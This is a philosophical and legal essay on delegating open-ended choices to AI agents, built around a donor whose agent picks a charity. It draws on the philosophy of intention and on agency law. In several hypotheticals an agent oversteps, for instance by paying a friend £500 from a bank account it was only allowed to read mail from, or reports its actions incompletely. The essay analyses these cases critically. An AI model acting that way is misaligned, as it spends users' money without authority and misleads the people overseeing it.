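The ambiguity has already arisen on a large scale among the annotators who help train AI models. Developers show them two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more responses like the preferred one. Anthropic, for example, largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, which in effect told them to judge by their own standards rather than the company's.

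Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, checked such choices against 21 principles that an earlier project had gathered from the public. For each pair of responses in two datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, they had the language model GPT-4o judge which response each principle favoured. If at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, they called it consensus, which leaves the annotator no discretion. If principles favoured different responses, they called it conflict, and the annotator's discretion was meaningful. If no principle favoured either response, they called it indifference, and the discretion was unconstrained.

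Conflict occurred in 15–20% of pairs. In the consensus cases, annotators chose against the principles 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That may be unfair, since neither dataset came with those 21 principles, and an annotator who carefully applied her own standard would look arbitrary when judged against a different one. The donor would be doing the same to her agent if she asked for its own view and then complained that it differed from hers.

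GPT-4o itself went against the consensus in under 1% of cases in both datasets. This is unsurprising, because the model had also decided what each principle favoured. For the same reason, the donor should not put much weight on an agent's report that its choice met her standard if the agent also worked out what that standard was.

She might try to remove the doubt by writing her values down. According to Buyl and colleagues, adding principles may reduce indifference but is likely to produce more conflict, while making principles more specific reduces conflict but may bring indifference back. If she writes only "local", that won't help the agent choose between the hospice and the food bank. If she adds "small" and "spends little on fundraising", one criterion may favour the food bank and the other the hospice, and the agent would have to decide which matters more even though she has given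 it a standard.

### Whether some standard always applies

Perhaps discretion without a standard never occurs. A donor who says "pick any charity" presumably doesn't mean one whose treasurer was just jailed for stealing its funds. If she says "do what you like with the money", she can still object if the agent spends it on something illegal. People rarely tell an agent to act reasonably, obey the law and avoid harming their interests, because they take it for granted. On this view, these standards apply to every instruction, and Dworkin's strong discretion does not exist. Hart offers some support, since he thought that officials who have a choice should make it responsibly, with regard to their office, and not on a whim.

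The objection does show that P is nearly always smaller than O. It does not show that P ever shrinks to one option. Hart's own example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American agency that set railway rates and had to make them "reasonable and fair". As Shaw recounts, a rate that holds the public to ransom fails that test, and so does one so low that nobody would bother to run a railway. In between are a great many rates, and "reasonable and fair" doesn't favour any of them. Implied standards work in much the same way for the donor. They exclude the fraudulent charity, the illegal payment and perhaps the charity that is suing her employer, and they leave thousands of others. The agent chooses under a standard at the edges and without one in the middle. (A grant with no edges would be different, since it is doubtful whether an agent that nobody could find wrong is still carrying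 out a delegation.)

Her interests are harder to fit into this reply. An agent that has to serve them should presumably pick whatever serves them best, and then P would contain one option, barring ties. This is right for some instructions. If she tells the agent to open any savings account, her having said "any" does little to justify choosing one that pays 2% over an otherwise identical one that pays 4%. But with a gift, she is no better or worse off whether the hospice or the lifeboats get the money, so the standard would have to come from her values, and those may not rank the two.

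Even if she ranks neither gift above the other, she may not value them equally. Suppose a local shop offers to add £10 to any gift to the lifeboats. If she valued the two gifts exactly equally, the £10 should tip her towards the lifeboats, but for many people it wouldn't. In that case she doesn't value them equally. Her values aren't fine-grained enough to put one above the other, and an agent that knew them perfectly would still have to choose.

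Dworkin could answer that she may have a ranking she hasn't worked out yet, just as one soldier may have more experience than another even when the sergeant can't tell. Sometimes she will, and an hour's thought might remind her that the hospice cared for her father. But it would be odd if reflection always produced an answer, and Hart thought there were areas where "reasonable and honest men may differ, however well informed". And if she says "any of these three", she has told the agent it needn't work out her ranking, whether or not she has one.

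Permission to choose any of the three charities doesn't permit every reason for choosing. If the agent picks one because that charity paid its developer a commission, she allowed the donation but can fairly complain about why the agent made it. Fiduciary duties limit investment managers in a similar way. Ruling out the commission still gives the agent no reason to prefer any of the three, so it could take the first in alphabetical order and she would have no complaint.

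## Whether the agent's choice carries out the principal's intention

The donor intended to give £5,000 to charity, and the agent sent it to a charity that runs eye clinics abroad. A sceptic can argue that this payment carried out nothing she intended:

1. To carry out an intention is to do what its content specifies.
2. The content of an open instruction does not specify the choice the agent makes.
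3. So the agent's choice carries out no intention of the principal.

The content of an intention is what the person intends to do or bring about. If the argument works, typing "research this and decide" is closer to leaving money on a bench and hoping than to delegating. The argument would also apply to human agents, so nobody who told a solicitor to "sort out the house sale" would have had an intention carried out. People could be wrong to think that intentions are carried out in all these cases, but showing this would require very secure premises.

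### What an intention has to specify

Premise 1 is ambiguous. On a strict reading, the content has to describe the act in full detail. On a loose reading, the act only has to satisfy the content.

If the strict reading were right, nobody would carry out an intention, because even "pay £50 a month to the hospice" leaves out the hour of the payment and the wording on the bank statement. The loose reading is far more plausible, but on that reading the conclusion doesn't follow, because paying an eye charity is one way of paying a charity. The argument looks convincing only if we read premise 1 loosely when we accept it and strictly when we draw the conclusion.

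The sceptic might reply that the hour of a payment doesn't matter, whereas the recipient is most of what matters about a gift. Premise 1 could then require the content of the intention to specify everything important about the act. This revised premise is false too. Suppose a man puts £20 in an envelope for whichever charity his church picks that month. The recipient is important and he leaves it to the church, but when the church sends the money on, he has given to charity as he intended. The sceptic is right, though, that the man's intention accounts for less of what happened than it would have if he had picked the charity himself.

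Premise 2 is false for some open instructions. "Pay the registered charity with the lowest running costs" picks out one charity without naming it, just as the lieutenant's order picks out five soldiers whose names he may not know. A principal can specify a choice without knowing what it is. The argument therefore applies only to instructions that leave several acceptable options.

Saying that the donor intended the money to go to *whichever charity the agent picks* could cover those cases too, but only trivially. That description also fits exactly one charity, so her intention would have specified the eye charity after all. But the agent can't get it wrong, as it can with "the charity with the lowest running costs", because any charity it picks becomes the charity it picked. If that were all she intended, the payment would carry out only her intention to let the agent choose. She also intended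 to give to charity, and the harder question is how the payment relates to that intention.

### One act under several descriptions

The main reply to the sceptic comes from the philosophy of action. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) describes a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills a house's supply with contaminated water that will poison the people inside. Many descriptions of what he is doing are true, including that he is making the pump click, but he is not doing all of those things intentionally. Anscombe's test is whether it makes sense to ask him "why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. If he answers "I didn't know I was", he is not doing it intentionally under that description.

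Donald Davidson made a similar point with the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. Davidson counted this as one action, which is intentional when described as turning on the light and unintentional when described as alerting the prowler.

The donor's payment also has several true descriptions. Before she reads the agent's report, she can explain why she gave £5,000 to charity, but if a friend asks why she gave it to an eye charity, she will say she didn't know she had. So she intentionally gave to charity but did not intentionally give to an eye charity, although a single payment did both. The sceptic has shown only that the payment carries out no intention *to give to an eye charity*.

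Anscombe's man moves his own arm, though, while the donor only typed. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, extends the idea to people who act through others. He starts with a spokesperson who reads out a message a group has agreed on. The members intend to announce that message, so their intention covers everything she does for them. Then he considers proxies with more freedom. If he gives someone a power of attorney over his investments and lets her invest according to her best judgment, he counts as buying and selling stocks and bonds, and he intentionally handles his investments through her. But he does not intentionally buy and sell the particular stocks she trades in his name.

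Ludwig also gives the example of a club whose members decide to hire office staff and leave the hiring to the president, who hires John Smith and Mary Jones. The club has hired Smith and Jones, but its members share no intention to hire those two. If someone says that the club hired Smith intentionally, Ludwig thinks this can only mean that the club intentionally hired staff or that the president intentionally hired Smith. So a club can do things its members know nothing about, as the donor did while she was at work. The trades and the hirings count as the principal's because the principal authorized the proxy, whether or not they carry out the principal's intention.

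One might object to Ludwig's inference that because the investor didn't intend the particular trades, he didn't make them intentionally. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman argued that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. His example is a player who plays two video games at once, trying to hit a target in each, and knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both. He can't rationally intend to hit both targets, and he has no more reason to intend one than the other, so he intends neither. But if he hits the left-hand target, he hits it intentionally, because he wanted to and was trying to. The investor was not trying to buy any particular shares and may never have heard of the company. Ludwig's conclusion about the trades therefore still holds, but it depends on what the investor was trying to do and what he knew, as well as on what he intended.

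Ludwig also points out that some verbs don't allow an intermediary. You can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. Similarly, citizens act through their legislators, but they don't vote on a bill when their legislators do. "Give" does allow an intermediary, so the donor has given to an eye charity. "Choose" and "think over" seem more like "butter". If what she really intended was to think hard about where her money should go, no agent could carry that out for her, however good its research.

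### When someone else fills in the plan

The descriptions show that a general intention can cover a particular payment, but they don't explain how the donor gets from the intention to the payment. On Bratman's theory, filling in a partial plan is part of carrying it out, because the plan creates the need to find means and limits which means are acceptable (*Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman, 2017). Someone who plans to fly home on Sunday and decides on Saturday to take the ten o'clock train to the airport is still carrying out her original intention, which required her to choose a way to get there.

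Bratman's traveller fills in her own plan. The donor's plan also poses a problem, whom to pay, and the agent works on it because the donor has that plan. Like the traveller, the donor deliberately left this part of her plan open. So far, it seems to make little difference whether she or the agent finds the answer.

It makes more difference to the filter. People filling in their own plans often rule out options that conflict with their other plans without noticing. Suppose the donor has promised £200 to sponsor her nephew's run for the children's hospital and meant it to come out of the £5,000. She didn't think of it as she typed, but she would have remembered once she started comparing charities. The agent knows nothing about the nephew and sends the whole sum abroad. People also revise a general plan while filling it in. After an evening of reading, she might have decided to give £3,000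 now and the rest next year, but an agent that finishes in ten minutes gives her no chance to reconsider.

Someone other than the donor can complete her plan. A secretary who had worked for her for years might have remembered the nephew before she did. But the agent needs to know about the plans that would have ruled options out. Otherwise it works from an incomplete version of her plan, and its choice may not fit the plan she actually has.

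Garcia-Godinez (2026) similarly argues in *Proxy Responsibility* that the principal and the proxy both intend the authorized action, though the principal may not intend the specific way the proxy carries it out. He is writing about proxies that have intentions. If an AI agent has none, his claim about the proxy would not apply to it, but the principal would still intend the authorized action, as the donor intends that a charity get the money.

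### Settling that a decision will be made

*How To Share An Intention* (Velleman, 1997) gives a reason to doubt that she can intend even that. It argues that intentions settle questions that are up to the person who has them. An intention settles a question in fact by causing it to turn out one way, and in the person's mind by representing it as turning out that way. A goal does neither. You can aim to win a research fellowship, but you probably can't intend to win it, because you know that a committee will decide.

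*Intending, Settling, and Relying* (Alonso, 2017) gives the usual version of what philosophers call the settle condition, which is that you may intend to do something only if you believe that you will do it if you intend to. This causes trouble for two people who intend to do something together, because the usual theories need, in Velleman's phrase, "more discretion than there is to go around". I can't regard myself as having decided what we will do while also thinking that it is still up to you.

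The condition explains why the donor did not intend to pay the eye charity. She left that choice to the agent, so she can't have regarded it as already decided. But the agent might also have stopped to ask her something, failed to pay, or sent the money to a political campaign. If the agent decides whether any charity gets the money, that is not up to the donor either, and she can only hope for it, like the applicant waiting for the committee. She then has no general intention for the payment to carry out, so the sceptic's conclusion was right, but for a different reason.

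Velleman himself gives part of an answer. A boss whose staff do whatever she tells them can form intentions about what they will do, because that is up to her. Bratman's reply also covers people who make up their own minds. Stephen Butterfill's lecture slides *Two Objections to Bratman* give the example of a parent who intends that his son tidy his room. According to Bratman, I can intend that we paint the house if I believe that you will intend it too if I do. Whether we paint it stays open until I form my intention, which settles it even though you decide for yourself. In a footnote to the published paper, Velleman says he is convinced that Bratman "has successfully refuted" his objection, and that he let it stand because Bratman quotes and discusses it.

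Abraham Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, is less satisfied. He starts from a simpler version, in which I form my intention because I predict yours. To rely on your intention, I have to think it is well founded. But you intend that we paint partly because you expect me to intend it. So I would have to predict my own intention in order to form it, and if I can already predict it, there is nothing left for me to decide. Bratman avoids this circle because I only need a belief about what you would do if I intended it. But Roth thinks this lets me regard myself as settling what we do without letting me regard you as settling it in the same way. He considers this a drawback but does not claim that it refutes Bratman.

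This drawback hardly matters in delegation. The donor only has to believe that if she intends a charity to get the money and says so, a charity will get it. She can believe this if the agent is reliable, without seeing the agent as an equal who settles the matter just as she does.

If the agent is unreliable, perhaps the donor can't intend the gift. If four out of ten such errands have ended with no payment, the settle condition implies that she is only trying to give. Alonso would probably be more lenient, since he thinks the condition should require reliance, not belief. On his view, a donor who is unsure about the agent could still intend the gift if she relied on it to give the money, for example by planning her other spending as though the money had gone.

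Bratman's reply also makes it clearer why she did not intend the gift to the eye charity. She could have typed that charity's name, and the agent would have paid it. She chose instead to settle only that the agent would pick a charity to receive the money, and left the choice of charity to the agent.

That division no longer holds if she knows what the agent will choose. Suppose she has given it the same instruction ten times, it has paid the same malaria charity every time, and she now gives the instruction again. If a payment to the hospice would have made her think something had gone wrong, she was using the instruction as an indirect way of paying the malaria charity, and her intention was specific. If the hospice would have suited her just as well, she foresaw the malaria gift without intending it.

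### Acting directly on another person's intention

Roth proposes that one person can act directly on another's intention. Suppose I let you decide where we have dinner on your birthday, and we go to the Indian restaurant you choose. I am acting on my intention to let you decide, but I must also be acting on your intention to go to that restaurant, or your decision wouldn't have settled where we eat. Your intention plays the same role in my thinking as my own earlier decisions. If I decided this morning to go for a bike ride, then in the afternoon I check the tyres and go, without reconsidering whether to go to the cinema instead.

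Roth's account of what would count as *not* doing this matters for delegation. If I go to the restaurant because I have just decided independently that it's a good idea, you didn't settle the matter, although we end up at the same table. Similarly, an AI agent could take it as settled that a charity will get the donor's money and look for one, or it could ask whether giving to charity is a good use of £5,000, conclude that it is, and pay. The payment would be identical, but only the first agent would have acted on her intention. We can tell them apart by asking what each would have done had it concluded that charity was a poor use of the money. The first would have paid a charity anyway, perhaps with a note about its doubts, and the second would have kept the money back.

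Deliberating afresh about the recipient is different, because she formed no intention about it for the agent to act on. Roth allows that someone who takes up another person's intention may in turn form intentions about the means. So the agent can act directly on her intention that a charity get the money while deciding for itself which one. How far Roth's idea applies depends on how much she has settled. If she says "find the cheapest way to send the hospice £5,000", nearly everything the agent does is acting on her intention. If she says "do some good with it", the agent still starts from something she settled, but it does nearly all of the thinking that leads to the payment.

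People can also revise intentions that they act on directly. Roth's diners can change their minds if they find the restaurant closed for a private party, and either of them may be the one to notice. So an agent can act on the donor's intention without being blindly literal. If it discovers that the account holds only £500 because of a bank error and stops to tell her, it treats her intention as she would have, as a plan that has run into a problem.

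Roth has another example that fits the case where the donor approves the payment herself. A driver in an unfamiliar city turns left because her guide tells her to. The guide wants to get onto Dunedin and from there to High Street, which leads downtown. Roth thinks the driver is turning left for these reasons, although she hasn't thought about them, because she is "entitled" to the guide's reasoning. She is entitled to it only if she could come to understand and endorse the reasons when someone explained them.

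Suppose the agent proposes the eye charity and the donor clicks "approve". She is paying an eye charity intentionally, because she knows what she is paying and means to pay it. On Roth's view she may also be acting for the agent's reasons, even if she only skimmed them. But if the agent's report leaves out what led it to choose the eye charity, she cannot come to understand those reasons and so may not be entitled to them. If she isn't, she has intentionally paid an eye charity, but not for the reasons the agent chose it. Roth describes his defence of this view as incomplete, and he had in mind people who can question each other. Whether the view extends to software depends partly on whether the agent can answer such questions truthfully.

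### Conditions for carrying out a general intention

The sceptic's premise 1, even on its loose reading, leaves something out. A charity might get £5,000 in a way that had nothing to do with the donor's intention, and what she intended would then be true without anyone having carried it out. An agent's choice carries out a general intention if it meets these conditions:

- **Fit.** What the agent does is an instance of what the principal intended, within any limits she took for granted.
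- **Cause.** It comes about because she intended it.
- **Route.** It comes about in a way that her intention allows.

Suppose the donor's brother also has access to her account and, while the agent is still reading, transfers the £5,000 to the hospice because he thinks savings are a waste. The payment fits her intention, but her intention did not cause it. Velleman, borrowing from John Searle, holds that an effective intention represents itself as causing the act. Someone who intends to take a walk intends to walk as a result of that intention. On that view, the donor intends a charity to receive her money as a result of her decision to give it.

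The route condition deals with causes that work in the wrong way. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire caused what he desired, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers have found it very hard to say in general which routes are right. The problem is a little easier in delegation, because the principal often says something about the route, as the donor did when she asked for research.

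A man tells an agent to buy his sister a birthday present for about £40, and it sends her a field guide to British birds. The present fits his instruction, the instruction caused the purchase, and the agent chose the book from among things a sister might like. By Ludwig's reasoning, he has intentionally given his sister a present but not intentionally given her a bird book. That seems right until she rings to thank him for remembering that she has taken up birdwatching. He hadn't remembered, and the agent had found it in her messages to him.

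The agent carried out his intention if he wanted her to have something nice on the day, but not if he wanted the gift to show that he had been thinking about her, because thinking about her is another thing nobody can do for him. With a slightly longer instruction, such as "she's taken up birdwatching, find her something for that", the thought would have been his and the agent would have supplied only the title.

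**A choice the principal disowns.** The donor reads the agent's report and says, "Eye clinics? I would never have given to that." Her reaction is evidence about whether the choice fits her intention, but it doesn't settle the question. She may mean only that she would have picked something else, as is true of many delegated choices. Or she may mean that the choice breaks a limit she took for granted. Suppose the charity makes patients attend a religious service before treating them, and she would have rejected that at once if asked beforehand. Then the agent's choice doesn't fit her intention.

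Altner and Rachar (2024), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on group agency, report a condition of Grace Paterson's that helps to separate these complaints. Paterson holds that a principal is responsible for a proxy's act as if it were the principal's own when the proxy is authorized and acts in a way that is coherent from the principal's perspective. Her concern is responsibility, but coherence is also a sensible test of whether a choice fits the principal's intention. A donor who finds eye clinics a dull choice can still see how someone could arrive at them from what she cares about, but she can't see that in a charity whose methods she abhors.

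The test has to concern the principal's perspective when she gave the instruction. If the charity's director is arrested a month later, the principal's horror is not evidence of what she intended. The test won't settle every case, because some questions had no answer at the time. She may never have considered whether she minded her money going abroad, and if asked, she might have said yes or no depending on the wording. The agent's choice then neither clearly fits her intention nor clearly falls outside it. If she is displeased when she gets home, she is forming a view on the subject for the first time.

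**A right result by chance.** Suppose the donor typed "find the best malaria charity and pay it". The agent compares a dozen, wrongly settles on a badly run one, and then copies the account number from the wrong line of its notes, so the money goes to the best charity on the list. The payment fits her intention and would not have happened without her instruction. But the agent has not carried out her intention, because the payment came about through two mistakes that cancelled out, which is not what she asked for. Hamblin's distinction between satisfying an instruction by accident and satisfying it whole-heartedly supports the same conclusion.

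An agent can sometimes leave a choice to chance and still carry out the principal's intention. If she had typed "pick any of these three", the agent could have drawn lots and the payment would have carried out her intention. But drawing lots among all the registered charities would not have done so if she had typed "research this and decide", even if the draw had selected the charity that careful research would have found. Luck can also affect the outcome after the agent has done everything properly. Suppose it compares the charities and picks a good one, and a week later a foundation makes an announcement nobody could have predicted, that it will double every gift made that month. The gift does twice the good she could have expected, but the agent still carried out her intention because it chose the charity in the way she asked.

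## Authority to act when no specific intention is carried out

When the donor's agent paid the eye charity, it carried out her general intention to give to charity, though she had no specific intention to help an eye charity. Ludwig's investor similarly has at least a general intention behind his proxy's purchase of shares. But an act can also belong to a principal when it goes against what she intended, because she gave the authority for it.

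Suppose the donor owns shares in BP and BT, decides to sell the BT shares, and types "sell the BP shares" by mistake. The agent has no reason to doubt her and sells them. She meant to keep BP, so the sale doesn't carry out her intention, and if BP rises by a third the next week, the sale wasn't in her interest either. It is still her sale, because she told the agent to make it, and she can't reclaim the shares from the buyer.

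An agent can also carry out a user's intention without authority. Suppose she has asked it only to sort her email, but it can also access her bank account. It finds her note to herself, "lend Tom £500 by Friday", and sends him the money. If all she wanted was for Tom to have the money by Friday, whoever sent it, the payment carries out her intention. But the agent had no authority to pay anyone, and the loan leaves her worse off because she turns out to need the money for rent.

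While a woman is away, her neighbour sees that her gutter has come loose and fixes it before a storm. He has acted in her interest, but she had no intention about the gutter and never asked him to fix it. If he puts his foot through the porch roof on the way down, the damage is his doing rather than hers.

These differences affect what she can complain about. She can say that the agent had no right to pay Tom, but not that it misjudged what she wanted. She has no complaint against the agent about the BP shares.

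### Owning an act without willing it

Thomas Hobbes based a theory of government on the idea that people can own acts they neither performed nor chose. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), he borrows his terms from the theatre. The "actor" speaks and acts, and the "author" owns those words and acts. Authority is the right to do an act, and an actor has it by commission or licence from the person whose right it is. An agreement the actor makes within his commission binds the author as if the author had made it himself.

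The author need not want the agreement or know about it. Whether the author owns it depends on how far the commission extends. Hobbes holds that if people give a representative authority "without stint" (without limit), they own everything he does in their name. If they limit it, "none of them owneth more than they gave him commission to act".

On this view, a donor who types "research and decide which charity" owns the agent's gift to the eye clinics, but would not own a payment to a political campaign. "Do what you like with it" comes close to giving the agent unlimited authority, so she would own even payments she would have forbidden if she had thought of them. As the instruction becomes more open, she owns more of what the agent does but has chosen less of it. Hobbes wanted this result because he was explaining how subjects could own the acts of a ruler with almost unlimited power, but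 a donor may see it as a good reason to add a limit.

Garcia-Godinez distinguishes being the author of an act from owning its consequences, which Hobbes treats as the same. If a company has a spokesperson announce a new policy and she uses derogatory language, the company announced the policy but may not be the author of her wording, though it may still have to answer for it. The donor's case is a little different because she delegated the choice of charity, while the company probably never considered giving its spokesperson discretion to use derogatory language.

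Hobbes also says that when an actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds only the actor, "there being no author but himself". This rule works when the actor is a person with property. But if an AI agent books a hotel for someone who never asked it to, the rule binds only the agent, which can't pay the hotel.

In *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau agreed that a people can hand over power to its rulers but denied that it can hand over its will. He thought a people can say that it now wills what a certain man wills, but not "What he wills tomorrow, I too shall will", because it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future.

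If the agent proposes the eye charity and the donor approves, she wills a choice it has already made. If she instead types "research this and decide", she would have to will in advance whatever it chooses. Rousseau would say that she has given it the power to pay, but that the choice is still not her will. This fits the eye charity well, since the payment takes effect as hers even though she didn't intend that recipient.

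Rousseau's reason for the distinction looks too strong for individuals, though. People often bind themselves by making promises, and on Bratman's theory plans would be useless if they settled nothing about tomorrow. The donor can intend now that the agent's choice take effect. But that is different from intending what the agent chooses, so the distinction holds without Rousseau's argument about the future.

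Rousseau lets rulers' commands count as the people's will if the people are free to oppose them and stay silent. A donor who is at work and hears nothing from her agent until the evening has had no chance to object. If the agent writes "paying the eye charity at six unless you object", her silence is some evidence of what she wants only if she has read the message.

### Wishes, interests and the agent's own judgment

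Neither chapter says how a representative should choose within his authority. Edmund Burke took up that question in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), after his fellow member for the city had argued that voters' instructions should bind their representatives. Burke thought a member should give great weight to voters' wishes and put their interests before his own. But he thought a member also owes voters his judgment, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion.

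Burke's reasons don't give an AI agent permission to overrule its principal. He grants that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail, and replies that it is a matter of reason and judgment. Which malaria charity prevents the most deaths is a matter of judgment in his sense, but whether a donor helps strangers with malaria or dying people in her own town is much more a matter of her will.

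He also objects to instructions because voters give them before the debate and hundreds of miles away from it. An agent that has read forty annual reports likewise knows more than a donor who has read none, so it has fair reason to question a guess she made beforehand. That is a weaker reason to go ahead without telling her, because the agent can send her its findings in seconds and she can reply from her desk.

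Burke's last reason doesn't apply to the donor. He said that once Bristol had elected him, he was a member of parliament and no longer just the member for Bristol, so he had to consider the good of the whole nation. The donor's agent has only one principal. If it chose malaria over the hospice because humanity would gain more, it would be acting on behalf of everyone, which nobody authorized it to do.

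Burke even thought that a town could have a representative without choosing one. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin explains that Birmingham elected no members of Parliament, but on Burke's view the members for Bristol could represent it because both places shared an interest in trade. As in the case of the neighbour and the gutter, the arrangement might serve Birmingham's interests well even though Birmingham had not authorized it.

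In the same book, Pitkin considers whether representatives should follow a mandate from voters or act independently. *Modes of Political Representation* (Andeweg and Thomassen, 2005) quotes her conclusion that both sides are right. A representative "must really act, be independent", while the people represented must in some sense act through him, so there must be no serious and lasting conflict between them. Someone who only relays messages or who ignores the people he speaks for isn't representing anybody. *Political Representation*, a paper in *Raisons politiques*, describes the resulting duty as acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to their wishes.

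In one of Pitkin's examples, a man called Jones, who is bad with numbers, sends someone to a financial conference in his place. The representative can't simply do what Jones would do, because Jones would panic at the figures and decide badly. Similarly, an agent that tries to predict which charity a donor would have picked may copy the mistakes she delegated to avoid. If she wants the best malaria charity but tends to fall for glossy brochures, the agent should pursue that aim and ignore her taste in brochures.

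Members of parliament seem to find the quarrel as artificial as Pitkin did. Andeweg and Thomassen report surveys that asked Dutch members whether they should vote by their own judgment or by their voters' views. Between 1972 and 2001, the share choosing their own judgment fell from 71% to 40%, while the share answering that it depends rose from 22% to 40%. Some of those who chose complained that it was a silly question. The figures cover about 130 politicians, whose answers may differ from how they voted.

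Andeweg and Thomassen suggest asking instead whether voters control a representative before he acts or afterwards. In one of their modes of representation, he acts first, on policies he thinks voters will come to appreciate, and they can vote him out if they don't. This suits voters who had no view beforehand, as the donor had none about eye clinics. But it depends on voters being able to dismiss him before he does much harm. A donor who gives an agent £100 a month can watch a few gifts and then stop, but if the agent gives away the whole £5,000 at once, dismissing it recovers none of the money.

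### What an open grant covers in law

Courts regularly have to decide what an agent was allowed to do under instructions that left most things out. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that law and computer science both recognise this as a problem of under-specification. The standard American statement of the legal rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow though it doesn't bind them.

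Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations", that the principal wishes it to act that way. A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys her wishes. So neither her private intention nor an unreasonable guess by the agent determines whether it has authority. This is why the BP sale was authorized.

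According to Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, this authority covers what the principal's words designate or imply, and also acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the word means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand in the circumstances. An agent that knew the donor always mixes up BP and BT would therefore have had no authority to sell BP.

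In one of the casebook's examples, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but may not sell a house. In another, Adam's job is to buy first-edition gaming books for Paul. He can sign a purchase agreement, but not one that also makes Paul take his old claims about school bullying to arbitration. This example follows a case in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed a hospital admission form containing an arbitration clause. The court held in 2018 that he had no authority to do so.

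The same year, an American appeals court held homeowners to terms printed on the packaging of shingles that their roofers had ordered and opened, because accepting the terms was part of buying shingles (American Law Institute, *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency*, 2018). An AI agent encounters such terms on nearly every site it uses. By analogy, the donor's agent could accept the ordinary conditions of a charity's payment page, but it would have no authority to leave a box ticked that makes a one-time gift monthly.

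Broader goals make this harder. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) asks whether an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months may use any such platform, or whether the instruction has implicit limits. The Restatement's test gives part of an answer. A reasonable person would see that the instruction covers buying stock and setting prices, and would hardly conclude that the principal wants the agent to sell counterfeit handbags. But two reasonable people might disagree about whether it covers choices such as selling at a loss to drive out a competitor.

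An agent's authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the police raid the eye charity after the agent has researched it but before the agent pays, the donor's instruction hasn't changed, but the agent can no longer rely on it. In practice this comes close to what Rousseau wanted, since an old grant of authority lapses once the agent has good reason to think the principal has changed her mind.

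Under the Restatement, an agent has a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit and may not use her property for its own purposes. Garcia-Godinez denies that such a duty is part of proxy agency in general, since a proxy can do exactly what the principal authorized without benefiting her. The two positions are compatible if the law adds duties to a relation that can exist without them. But the duties also affect how an agent should interpret an instruction such as "open any savings account".

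Older cases relied heavily on the distinction between general and special agents. A general agent runs a continuing business for the principal, as a shop manager does, while a special agent handles a single transaction. In an example from the textbook chapter *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, Sam appoints Alberta to find a buyer for his land at $150,000 or more. She finds one at $160,000, but her signature on the contract doesn't bind Sam, because he asked her only to find a buyer.

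Courts gave more protection to outsiders who dealt with a general agent. In the English case *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), the owner of a beerhouse had forbidden his manager to buy cigars on credit. The manager bought them anyway, and the owner had to pay. The Restatement reaches similar results mostly through apparent authority, which depends on what the outsider could reasonably believe because of something the principal said or did.

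An agent given £5,000 to make one gift resembles a special agent. An always-on assistant that has ordered someone's groceries, travel and office supplies for a year is much more like the beerhouse manager. If its owner has set a private limit of £200 per order and it places an order for £900, a supplier who has filled its orders all year has a good argument for payment.

### Approving an act afterwards

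Suppose the agent did send the £5,000 to a political campaign, which the donor's instruction didn't cover. She reads the report and says she is happy with the donation. Lawyers call this ratification. Under the Restatement's definition, a principal who affirms an earlier act gives it effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". The American Law Institute quotes this definition in a report on a case about unsolicited text messages.

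A user's approval does not ratify an agent's act if the agent's report left out relevant facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all the relevant events. A donor who clicks a thumbs-up under "your gift is on its way!" has not ratified the gift if the agent left out that the money went to a politician.

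Ratification makes the payment hers, but it doesn't make it intended, because an intention that an act carries out has to help bring the act about. The law can backdate the consequences of her approval, but she still gave it after the payment was made. The words "as if" in the legal definitions imply that the agent had no authority at the time, and California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, quotes a 1955 decision that describes ratification as the "subsequent adoption" of an unauthorized act. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, calls the doctrine useful in practice and "somewhat ragged" in theory.

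Her approval may still show what she intended. If the agent paid a hospice in the next county and she says "yes, that's the sort of place I meant", she is reporting an intention she already had. If the bank holds the payment until morning, and she sees it that evening and chooses not to stop it, its completion is intentional on her part. Her approval can also widen the agent's future authority. If she says she is pleased with the political donation, the agent may reasonably think next year that donations to campaigns are acceptable.

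The gift to the eye charity needs no ratification, because her instruction already covered it. Praising the agent's choice afterward would not be ratifying it, and the gift is still hers even if she tells the agent it chose badly.

### Whether software can hold authority

The Restatement's rules apply to agents who are legal persons, such as human beings and companies. Its definition of agency requires the principal to assent to "another person" acting for her, and its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, the donor used a tool to pay the eye charity, much as she might use a standing order.

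American law on electronic contracts uses the word "agent" but takes a similar view. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has enacted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no person knew of its terms. In their comments, the drafters described the program as its user's tool, but they also foresaw programs that act autonomously and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

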